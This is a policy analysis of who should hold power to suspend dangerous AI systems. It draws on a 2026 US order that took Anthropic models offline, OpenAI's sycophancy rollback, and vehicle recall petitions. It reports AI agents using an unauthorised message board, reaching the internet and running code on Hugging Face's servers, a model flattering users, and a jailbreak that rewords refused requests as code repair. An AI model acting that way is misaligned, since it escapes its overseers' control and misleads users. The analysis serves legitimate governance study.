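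Anthropic also asked an outside expert, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. She says the company is not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports her finding that the researchers had reworded a refused request as ordinary repair work and then carried out further steps by hand. She thought this was the kind of help defenders need, and that any attempt to block it "would only weaken the model for defense". She was partly right, because although Anthropic did block the technique, it admits that the new classifier also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding.

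Anthropic's tests are good evidence that what Amazon specifically demonstrated gave an attacker little that was new. They don't rule out that the same trick would have worked on something worse, and an official with a few hours to decide would reasonably fear that. Anthropic says no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The NSA's assessment might settle the matter, but officials described it to reporters only as "proof". On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they did say that about the old safeguards, the department's case looks even weaker.

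### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

Sacks says the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Sacks wrote that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that senior officials called the export controls a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. An Anthropic source told her that the company had 90 minutes and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

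In both accounts, the government demanded action before it sent the letter, and Anthropic left the models running. The timing is harder to reconcile. An official told Axios that talks with the company had gone on for hours, starting early Friday, while a person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and were speaking to him within 75 minutes.

Ninety minutes is enough time to switch off a hosted model but hardly enough to train and test a new classifier, so the demand was in effect for withdrawal. Anthropic could have met it by pausing Fable 5 for the weekend while it examined the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to "fix or pause access", the order "would have never happened". Nobody can check that claim, but a voluntary pause would probably have harmed the company less than 18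 days offline did.

The two sides also disagree about the evidence. Anthropic says the government gave it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak and that the letter contained no specifics. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass, and Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order, but it did not know why the government treated that report as an emergency.

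A source told Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that the White House acted partly on suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this with the company. If the suspicion did drive the decision, Amodei spent three calls responding to a different allegation.

The government's motives are hard to separate from its earlier disputes with Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened the company with export controls weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the military wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose and the company insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and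 mass domestic surveillance. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled the label unlawful and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Sacks denied any connection between the Pentagon dispute and the June order. Lin's ruling does not prove him wrong, since it concerned a different decision by a different department. But the letter gave no reasons, so Anthropic's other customers and its competitors could not tell whether the order was a security measure or a punishment.

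### The "is informed" letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, sends these letters to tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has sent these letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing public rules.

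A federal agency that wants to bind a whole industry normally has to publish a draft rule and invite comments. An "is informed" letter avoids this because it applies an existing regulation to one company. That regulation bars exporters from shipping an item without a licence once BIS has told them they need one. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts export control decisions from most of the general statute on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. BIS therefore doesn't have to hold a hearing or show the company its evidence before sending the letter.

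Lutnick cited two provisions. One lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Neither clearly supports the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the first provision concerns a defined set of countries, while the order covered foreign nationals from every country, including Canada and Britain. The four House members asked whether, in using the second, the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section of the statute requires.

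The order was formally a licensing requirement, so Anthropic could have applied for permission. But Lutnick demanded an "individually-validated license", and the company says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The order had no expiry date and would last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

The department's authority depended on Anthropic exporting something. Rozenshtein considers three possible exports: the model's weights (its parameters), its outputs, and access to the running model.

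The weights are the easiest to treat as technology under export law. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Customers never receive the weights of a hosted model, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the flaw.

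The models' outputs are a more promising legal basis. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone operate a cyber weapon might qualify, but a cooking recipe would not. To ban every output, the department would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, so the legal question still depends on the disputed facts.

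The department's own record weighs against treating access itself as an export. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not consider remote use of cloud software an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export controls, which it would have had little reason to do if BIS already had that power. Harvard Law Review adds that the rules exclude even object code, the form of a program that computers run, from deemed exports, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

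The department's best reply is distillation, which means training a new model on many of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If a rival can copy a model's abilities from enough answers, access looks like a slow transfer of technology. But object code also allows slow, imperfect reconstruction, and the regulations still exclude object code.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the order, before Bloomberg had published the letter. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", and the old BIS opinions make his view more convincing. No court has resolved the question in this case. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a US customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the suit once access returned, according to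 Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic had switched the models off 11 days before Legion sued. A company facing criminal penalties has little reason to keep a model running while it finds out whether the order is legal.

### What the shutdown did to users, defenders and allies

Users lost access to Fable 5 three days after it launched, and the outage lasted about 18 days. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most people could fall back on a weaker one. They had also had little time to come to depend on Fable 5. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it, but Nolan's report of his remarks describes no harm to a patient.

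Organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend their systems lost access to it for two weeks if they were on Lutnick's list and longer if they were not. Axios wrote that the loss had "stunted" the cyber capabilities of US allies. None of the reports identifies a break-in that Mythos 5 would have prevented or an attack that the shutdown prevented.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter warning that it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while adversaries were advancing. They also argued that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The second claim weakens the first, because defenders lose less when a model is suspended if they can get similar help elsewhere. But the two claims can both be true if they apply to different kinds of work. Several models could do the routine code review in Amazon's report, while Mythos stood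 out for chaining vulnerabilities into a complete attack, and defenders who wanted to test their systems against such attacks had no obvious substitute.

Politicians abroad reacted within a couple of days. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The European Commission warned that controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The shutdown did real diplomatic damage, but the claim that European countries will now build their own models is a prediction. So is the warning by Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress that developers might tell the government less about their models in future. Anthropic's share prospectus also warns that government actions could reduce its revenue, as Business Standard's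 *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported in October. Companies list such risks before they sell shares, so the warning doesn't show how much the June shutdown cost.

Other developers may have become more cautious after the shutdown. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June one of them released new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. The shutdown may not have been the reason, because an executive order of 2 June had already set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on releases.

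### Who held the four powers

Amazon and the other callers raised the alarm, though it is unclear from the published accounts whether Jassy asked for a shutdown or only passed on a finding. A handful of officials decided to take the models offline, reportedly with the president's approval. Lutnick signed the order, and Anthropic carried it out. Lutnick then decided when to lift the order, while Anthropic made the repair and switched the models back on.

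The order's weakest point was that one official both imposed it and judged whether to end it, with no deadline or published test. Switching a hosted model back on takes no longer than switching it off. Anthropic carried out the stop in less than five hours, then spent almost all of the following 18 days persuading the government and building the new classifier.

The order also matched the danger poorly. Lutnick sorted users by nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to comply exactly, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass. It would have made more sense to suspend only the dangerous function, which Anthropic could have done by sending all of Fable 5's cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 for a few days and leaving the rest of the model running. Weaker evidence would have justified a stop that narrow.

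The worldwide shutdown was probably a false alarm if Amazon's report was all the government had, but it may not have been if the NSA had found something worse or a Chinese group really was using the bypass. Even knowing whether it was a false alarm wouldn't show how often officials get such decisions wrong. This administration was already fighting Anthropic, so the case is also a poor guide to how it would have treated a company it liked.

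### Amazon as an informant

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It also rents computing power to Anthropic, sells access to its models and develops competing models. A shutdown could therefore hurt Amazon as an investor and help it as a rival. Amazon has not explained its motives. Its spokesperson said only that "it’s not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it does not share the details.

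The report could be true even if the motive behind it was bad. Anthropic's own tests confirmed that the bypass worked, and few outsiders would have had the staff to find it within two days of launch. An authority that ignored informants with something to gain would lose some of its best information. Drug makers have also petitioned regulators about their rivals' products, but a petition to the FDA is normally public, so the rival can answer it and anyone can see who filed it and what they want. Jassy made his case to Bessent by phone, so Anthropic could respond only to what officials chose to tell it. The public doesn't know who the five other companies were or whether they compete with Anthropic.

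The call also depended on Jassy's position. He was already due to speak to the White House that Thursday, and he reached the treasury secretary the same day. If the researcher in the hospital example had found the same bypass, the most direct route would have been to email Anthropic.

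## What is the case for each possible holder?

The main candidates for the authority to suspend a dangerous AI system are the company that runs it, the executive branch of government, an independent agency, the courts, and a wide group of outsiders such as users and researchers. Some people would prefer that nobody held a general power of this kind. If the model is hosted, the company will usually carry out the suspension whoever holds the authority, so the dispute is mostly about who may request a suspension and who decides.

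### The company that runs the system

The company already has most of what it needs to suspend a system. It sees the logs before anyone else, its engineers know the model, and it can switch off a hosted system without asking permission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants regulation but accepts part of this case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He cites the argument, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs.

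OpenAI showed what a company can do in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not have to prove to anyone that the update was dangerous before withdrawing it.

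However, some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. They had not named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it. The other evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". OpenAI had the evidence first, as defenders of company control would expect, but gave more weight to the update's popularity. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) adds that the rollback followed widespread complaints, so OpenAI's own monitoring may not deserve all the credit for the speed.

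The rollback also left users with a working ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do if a stop threatened its revenue. Justin Cappos, a professor quoted in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, says competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and he does not want the industry to police itself.

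A company can weaken the incentive by fixing the rule in advance. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it is building towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In the meantime, it relies on its 30-minute rule for responders. A fixed rule is better than leaving a tired engineer to weigh an alert against the company's revenue. But OpenAI still decides what counts as severe, and Goryachev observes in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (2026) that it also controls the timetable. OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule mainly as a safeguard for its research systems. The alerts are meant to detect dangerous actions by a model, so they might not catch a chatbot that recommends the wrong drug.

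OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face break-in offers evidence for both sides. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how significant what the team had found was. Their staff rebuilt the affected server, incidentally erasing the board, and restarted the tests. Agents had a new board by 8 July and were running code on Hugging Face's servers three days later. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), safety experts argued that the models may have crossed a line at which OpenAI's own policy required a pause in development. OpenAI did later pause part of the training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company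 made this costly decision voluntarily, but only after the break-in.

### The executive branch

In June, asking Anthropic to act was not enough, and David Sacks took this as a sign that the company put its product ahead of safety. Even someone who doubts his account of the danger can accept that a government without the legal power to order a suspension can only keep asking for one.

The executive may also know things that a company doesn't. An intelligence agency might learn that a hostile state has gained access to a model, but be unable to explain how it knows. A government can also order several companies to act at the same time. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, an older post by a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, warns that governments have no infrastructure for this. It proposes switches for companies and governments, and possibly an international one, along with regular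 drills. Drills would at least show whether the switches work. One suggested drill would shut down every advanced AI service for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that failed to comply.

ControlAI's US director, Connor Leahy, has endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act, arguing in Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement that officials need to be able to switch off AI systems that endanger national security. The bill's Republican sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, describes human control over AI as a matter of stewardship and says AI should keep advancing.

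Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, argues that the June order shows the need for his bill, because officials had to improvise with a trade law and "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." He compares his proposal to the powers of the FDA, NHTSA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission over dangerous products. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because NHTSA must let a carmaker respond before ordering a recall, and a commission, rather than a cabinet secretary, leads the consumer agency. Under Lieu's bill, the homeland security secretary could order a stop and hear the company's objections afterwards. Lieu also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability, but the poll does not show that voters want the homeland security secretary to control it.

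The main worry about executive power is that officials will use it arbitrarily. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that the June order created a tool that any administration could use against a company it finds inconvenient, without showing harm. It says the same jailbreak worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, yet the government imposed no similar controls on that model. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also considers the order arbitrary and wants Congress to pass a framework for governing AI. The administration's own AI testing unit is the public body best placed to check its claims, but Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, says in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the administration told the unit to stop publishing while Anthropic carried out the order.

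Lieu answers that a law would replace improvisation with defined incidents and graded measures. This would protect better against a careless secretary than against a vindictive one, who would still judge whether an incident had occurred and could keep the supporting intelligence secret. A court could review the order, but only after the model was offline.

### An independent agency

Supporters of an independent agency want the government to be able to compel a company, but only under published standards and with written reasons. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Rasser proposes that Congress create an agency to review frontier models for 30 days before release. If a credible and acute threat appeared later, the agency could conduct an emergency review within 72 hours and then issue a temporary order. An independent evaluator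 would have to validate the finding, and the order would lapse unless the agency published its reasons. The agency would have 30 days to produce a full written determination, and the government would bear the burden of proof throughout.

The agency's response would depend on the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring. For more serious dangers, the agency could restrict access or require closer logging, and an acute national security threat could justify an emergency order.

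Amodei had called for something similar in an essay two days before the government shut down his models. In the essay, published on 10 June according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he says the government should treat frontier models like aircraft, with mandatory tests and the power to block or reverse a release. This power would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. He also asks for protection against political favouritism, so his objections to the June order do not contradict his proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts his proposal with one OpenAI published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator could not block deployment.

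Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* partly addresses this concern, since its rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A small competitor would be exempt until it grew, although a large company would still find compliance easier than one that had just crossed the threshold.

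In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado puts the company's procedural rights first. She wants written notice, a chance to respond and fix the problem, fixed timelines and a way to appeal. Under her proposal, the government in the June case would have disclosed the jailbreak to Anthropic in confidence and given it a set period to patch its safeguards. If that failed, regulators could have restricted the dangerous function before considering a global shutdown.

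She also wants the government to show, before it restricts an American hosted model, that the dangerous capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems. This test makes sense for hacking, because an attacker can use another model, but it would be a poor one for medical advice. If several models can be tricked into recommending thalidomide to a pregnant patient, patients at a hospital that uses one of them are still at risk.

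An agency may be too slow. Under Rasser's plan, a model could keep running for three days during the emergency review, and the full determination could take another 30 days. The June order lasted 18 days, so his agency might have taken longer to resolve the case, but it would have imposed a narrower restriction and given an explanation. Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough because the agency would only have to check one specific claim against what it had already learned before release. That is plausible for a jailbreak that someone can demonstrate, but less so for a subtle fault like sycophancy, which OpenAI failed to catch in its own tests.

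No such agency exists. The closest is CAISI, which has carried out more than 40 evaluations. But according to Rasser, it has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year.

Capture is harder to fix with money. An agency that depends on a few companies for access and expertise may come to see problems their way. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei uses as a model, had delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. After the second fatal crash, on 10 March 2019, the agency took three days to ground the aircraft, after China and the European Union had already done so.

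Rasser replies that the current system is worse, because a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary led to the June shutdown. He would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, fund the agency with public money instead of industry fees, and restrict moves between the agency and the companies. These protections are sensible, but fixed terms may protect the leaders less than they appear to. In July 2025, the Supreme Court let President Trump remove three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission while they challenged their dismissal. Captured agencies also do much of their damage by failing to act. Rasser's plan would make the agency explain its orders, but it gives outsiders no right to demand an emergency review, so the agency could ignore a warning without giving a reason.

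### Courts

A judge does not sell AI models or answer to the president, and normally has to hear both sides and give public reasons. Courts can also make a company hand over evidence, which members of Congress have found difficult to do by letter. According to Goryachev, 31 of them sent OpenAI more than 23 questions about the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was working on automated shutdown but did not provide the logs. The Office of Rep. Casar published a follow-up letter calling the response "insufficient". In a lawsuit, OpenAI would risk sanctions if it defied a judge's order to disclose the logs.

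Getting that far is difficult. A plaintiff usually has to present a plausible case before obtaining the defendant's documents, and may need those documents to make the case plausible. The plaintiff also needs standing, which generally requires an injury. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order, had an obvious one. According to Rasser, it told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business. The hospital's researcher has no such injury. So in practice it's easier to sue over an unnecessary suspension than to sue for a necessary one.

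Congress could include a right to sue in an AI law, as it did in the Clean Air Act, but plaintiffs in federal court would still have to show an injury. States have more freedom to let people sue in state courts.

Courts can check the government as well as companies. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was likely unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. The ruling that the Pentagon's label on the company was unlawful came in August, about five months after the Pentagon imposed it. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but then has little time to understand the technology.

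Colgan and colleagues conclude that if a company refuses to stop a system, the realistic way to shut it down would be through the courts, with several legal uncertainties. They also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

### Users, deployers, researchers and the public

Outsiders sometimes notice what a company misses. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion into its systems on 16 July, and OpenAI did not link its own agents to it until 20 July. Outsiders may also find what a company has left out. In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites reporting by The New York Times that the company gave independent auditors data on only one week of the operation. Researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts, and the letter suggests that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

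ControlAI warns that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system could need hours or days to find the right people and persuade them to act. A formal right to petition would give that developer an official channel for raising the problem, and shared authority could let several kinds of outsider start the suspension process.

But outsiders also produce a lot of noise. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had reported a fault each week, someone would have had to read 5,000 reports a week. Users can also give conflicting feedback. OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped weaken the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The users who tested the update liked it and would have voted to keep it online, but specific complaints from other users helped expose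 the fault. Outsiders are therefore more useful for providing evidence than for voting on whether to suspend a system.

Another problem with a national vote is that it could suspend a model in which no one had found a fault. Half of US adults say AI development should be paused, according to a poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier, and people who hold that view might reasonably vote to suspend any powerful model.

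Some outsiders also have ulterior motives. A rival can gain customers from a shutdown, and a campaign group can gain attention by demanding one. A public petition would at least let independent researchers test the claim, but the details of any working jailbreak would have to stay confidential until the company had fixed the flaw, because publishing them would help attackers.

Letting outsiders petition for a suspension is much less risky than letting them stop a system directly, because a bad petition wastes the authority's time, while a bad stop can cut off every user. As Goryachev notes, deployers already have a limited power to stop a system, since they can shut down their own integration. The hospital could therefore protect its own patients immediately and petition the authority to protect patients elsewhere.

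### No general power at all

Some critics think a general shutdown power would fail in the emergency meant to justify it. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an op-ed by lawyers and technologists, begins with a rogue AI that has attacked air traffic control and locked out its controllers by changing the passwords on its own servers. A switch that depends on those servers might not work either. The writers argue that a mandatory kill switch would also create new risks for infrastructure, and they prefer rigorous testing, security by design and systems that can withstand failures.

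Stopping one model may also achieve little when others can do the same thing. Krikorian, who does not reject shutdown powers altogether, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In the week of the June order, the Chinese company Moonshot released a coding model, Kimi K2.7-Code, under a permissive licence. Krikorian does not claim that it matched Mythos, but he argues that export controls can only create delay and friction. Maldonado adds that a shutdown may push users towards models that no US authority can patch or switch off.

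Similar doubts have arisen in Britain. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the government there rejected calls for a kill switch in September. A British switch could stop a service in Britain, but not an American company running the same model elsewhere.

Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. A company can benefit from a frightening story about a rogue model, because the story makes its product sound powerful and draws attention away from ordinary security failures. Klonick's argument has some support from OpenAI, which admits in its own account that it had not applied its usual safeguards to the tests.

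These are good arguments against relying on a switch but weaker ones against having it. Better testing would prevent some emergencies, but GPT-4o's faulty update passed OpenAI's tests, and the company still needed a way to withdraw it. A power that cannot stop an escaped AI could still stop a hosted chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice. The United States had no general shutdown power in June, but officials used another law to bring about a shutdown. Critics could reply that Congress should narrow that law too, but a government facing what it believes is an emergency will probably look for another way to act.

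### The factual questions behind the disagreement

This dispute is partly about values, such as how much to trust a government with secret evidence. Much of the rest depends on facts that each side tends to assume.

Whether outsiders should be able to have a system stopped on request depends partly on how often they are right. If only one request in a hundred identifies a system that should be stopped, stopping on the request alone makes sense only if leaving such a system running does more than 99 times as much harm as a needless stop. People who want companies to decide tend to expect few requests to be right, while people who favour petitions expect outsiders to catch dangers that nobody else reports.

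How often outsiders act in bad faith also matters, as does whether an authority can tell. A rival's warning is useful if it is accurate, but if most self-interested requests are baseless, the authority needs a way to reject them quickly so that they don't delay valid ones.

Petitions may also be too slow. In June, the executive got two models offline within five hours of sending its letter. OpenAI needed about two days to restore the old GPT-4o after recognising the problem, and Rasser's agency would allow itself three days before issuing an order. Somebody already considered those cases urgent. An ordinary petitioner may wait much longer, and a right to an answer is of little use if everyone has stopped using the model by then.

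The harm from a wrong stop is the hardest to estimate. Krikorian reports that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview in a single release, which gives some idea of what defenders could lose if a similar model were suspended. Maldonado expects businesses to spread their work across several suppliers and to hesitate before using American models for critical operations. Nobody has added up these losses for June. Officials could act on weaker evidence if the losses were small, but if they were large, even a fairly reliable informant should not be able to stop a model for everyone.

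Records of vehicle and drug petitions show how often petitioners succeed, what some of them want, and how long regulators take to answer, but they can't establish what would be lost by shutting down an AI system.

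## How well have public petitions for vehicle recalls worked?

The law gives NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, 120 days to answer a defect petition. One petition led to a recall of Jeeps in which dozens of people had died. But NHTSA usually answers late, sometimes by years. There seems to be no published figure for how many petitions it grants or how many end in a recall.

### From petition to recall

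Drivers can report a problem to NHTSA by filing a complaint or a petition. A complaint describes one incident, and NHTSA received 75,267 of them in 2019. A petition presents evidence of a problem in many vehicles, and NHTSA must give a decision only on petitions.

Under U.S. law (*49 USC 30162*), "any interested person" may petition for a vehicle recall. Consumer groups, crash investigators and even an investor betting against a carmaker have done so. The petition must include the petitioner's name and address, facts that the petitioner believes justify a recall order, and a brief description of that order. The petitioner doesn't have to prove that the defect exists.

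NHTSA's engineers review the petition and can ask the manufacturer for data. According to NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021), the agency may also consider its resources, its priorities and its chances of winning in court. It can therefore turn down a petition about a genuine fault because other work seems more urgent. If it denies a petition, it must publish its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

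A granted petition leads to an investigation, which may end in a recall. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Petitions for Rulemaking, Defect, and Noncompliance Orders* requires NHTSA to start the investigation promptly. NHTSA first does a preliminary evaluation, which it aims to finish in 120 days. If the problem still looks serious, NHTSA moves on to an engineering analysis, with vehicle tests and surveys, for which it allows a year. It can then ask the manufacturer to recall the vehicles, and order a recall if the manufacturer refuses.

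Manufacturers often start a recall before NHTSA closes its investigation. They did so in 290 of the 577 investigations that Damavandi and Astvansh cover in *Unveiling Regulatory Operations*, all closed between 2009 and May 2021.

However, NHTSA sometimes asks for a recall and then drops the matter. In 1989 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, listed 25 such cases involving about 37 million vehicles. GAO's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that NHTSA closed 21 of them because it judged the risk too small to pursue. In nine of the investigations, the manufacturer had already done something that NHTSA considered sufficient, such as recalling some of the cars.

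### What a petitioner can do after a denial

After a denial, a petitioner can send NHTSA new evidence but has almost no chance of getting a court to overturn the decision. GAO traces this to *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. The exceptions are narrow, such as when an agency has in effect abandoned its duties. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit applied the ruling to a petition from the Center for Auto Safety. It found that vehicle safety law gave judges "no law to apply", meaning no standard for deciding whether NHTSA had been wrong to refuse.

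The Center wanted Congress to let courts overturn arbitrary denials of petitions. A Senate committee approved the change in 1989, but the full Senate removed it from the bill. Transportation officials feared a flood of lawsuits that would take engineers and lawyers away from the defects NHTSA had chosen to investigate. The Center's director replied that the legal test would be too demanding for petitioners to file that many lawsuits. He thought the main benefit would be that NHTSA would have to consider possible opposition before denying a petition.

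The director had the better argument. According to the Senate committee, petitioners had challenged only one denial in court since Congress created the petition process in 1974. For most of that time, the Supreme Court had not yet ruled against such suits, so petitioners had less reason to think suing was hopeless.

A petitioner might have more success suing over a late answer, since courts can order an agency to take a step that a statute requires. But a court could only order NHTSA to decide the petition, not to grant it. An AI law could protect petitioners better by specifying when the authority must grant a petition, for instance when someone demonstrates a repeatable fault that could kill a user. Judges would then have a standard for reviewing a refusal.

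### How long petitioners wait

In 2014 the Associated Press reviewed all 15 petitions that drivers had filed since 2010. Claims Journal reported that NHTSA had missed the deadline in 12 of them, and that in eight it took more than a year to open an investigation or close the case. One petitioner, a consumer group in North Carolina, had been waiting since February 2012 for a decision on Nissan trucks whose coolant could leak into the transmission. Drivers were filing only three or four petitions a year, so their number can't explain the delays.

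The Transportation Department's auditors later found similar problems. In *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*, the department's inspector general (2023) examined 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019, including three petitions that had been open for 339 days on average. A smaller sample from 2021 included one petition, which had been open for 175 days, but a single petition can't establish a trend. One petitioner waited 331 days to learn that NHTSA was granting the petition, and NHTSA took 695 days to deny another. It did publish its denials within 45 days of deciding, as the rules require.

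The investigations that follow take even longer. In the 2018–2019 sample, preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days and engineering analyses for 1,001. A petition that went through every stage at these speeds would take more than five years to resolve, though the manufacturer might start a recall sooner. NHTSA told the auditors that it does not wait for an investigation to close to hold a manufacturer accountable, and that it sometimes keeps a case open to supervise a recall. This is a reasonable defence of long investigations but a weaker excuse for answering petitions late, because the answer only settles whether to investigate.

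Recent petitioners have also waited a long time. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition, DP22-004* (2024), about truck trailers, appeared nearly two years after the petition. In July 2026, NHTSA rejected a petition about the emergency door releases in a Tesla, 259 days after the date on the petitioner's letter (*Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition*, 2026). Even if NHTSA used all 45 days allowed for publication, it missed the deadline by about three months. The longest delay found here was more than seven years. NHTSA received a petition in January 2013 about steering parts that could come apart, and published its notice on the petition in April 2020 (NHTSA, 2020). These are individual cases, so they don't show what a typical petitioner can expect today.

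### How often petitions succeed

Damavandi and Astvansh studied 577 closed investigations, of which 309, or 54%, led to at least one recall. This is not the success rate for petitions, because about 71% of the investigations were preliminary evaluations or engineering analyses, which NHTSA opens only after deciding that a problem deserves investigation. Many petitions never get that far, and Damavandi and Astvansh do not report a separate rate for them.

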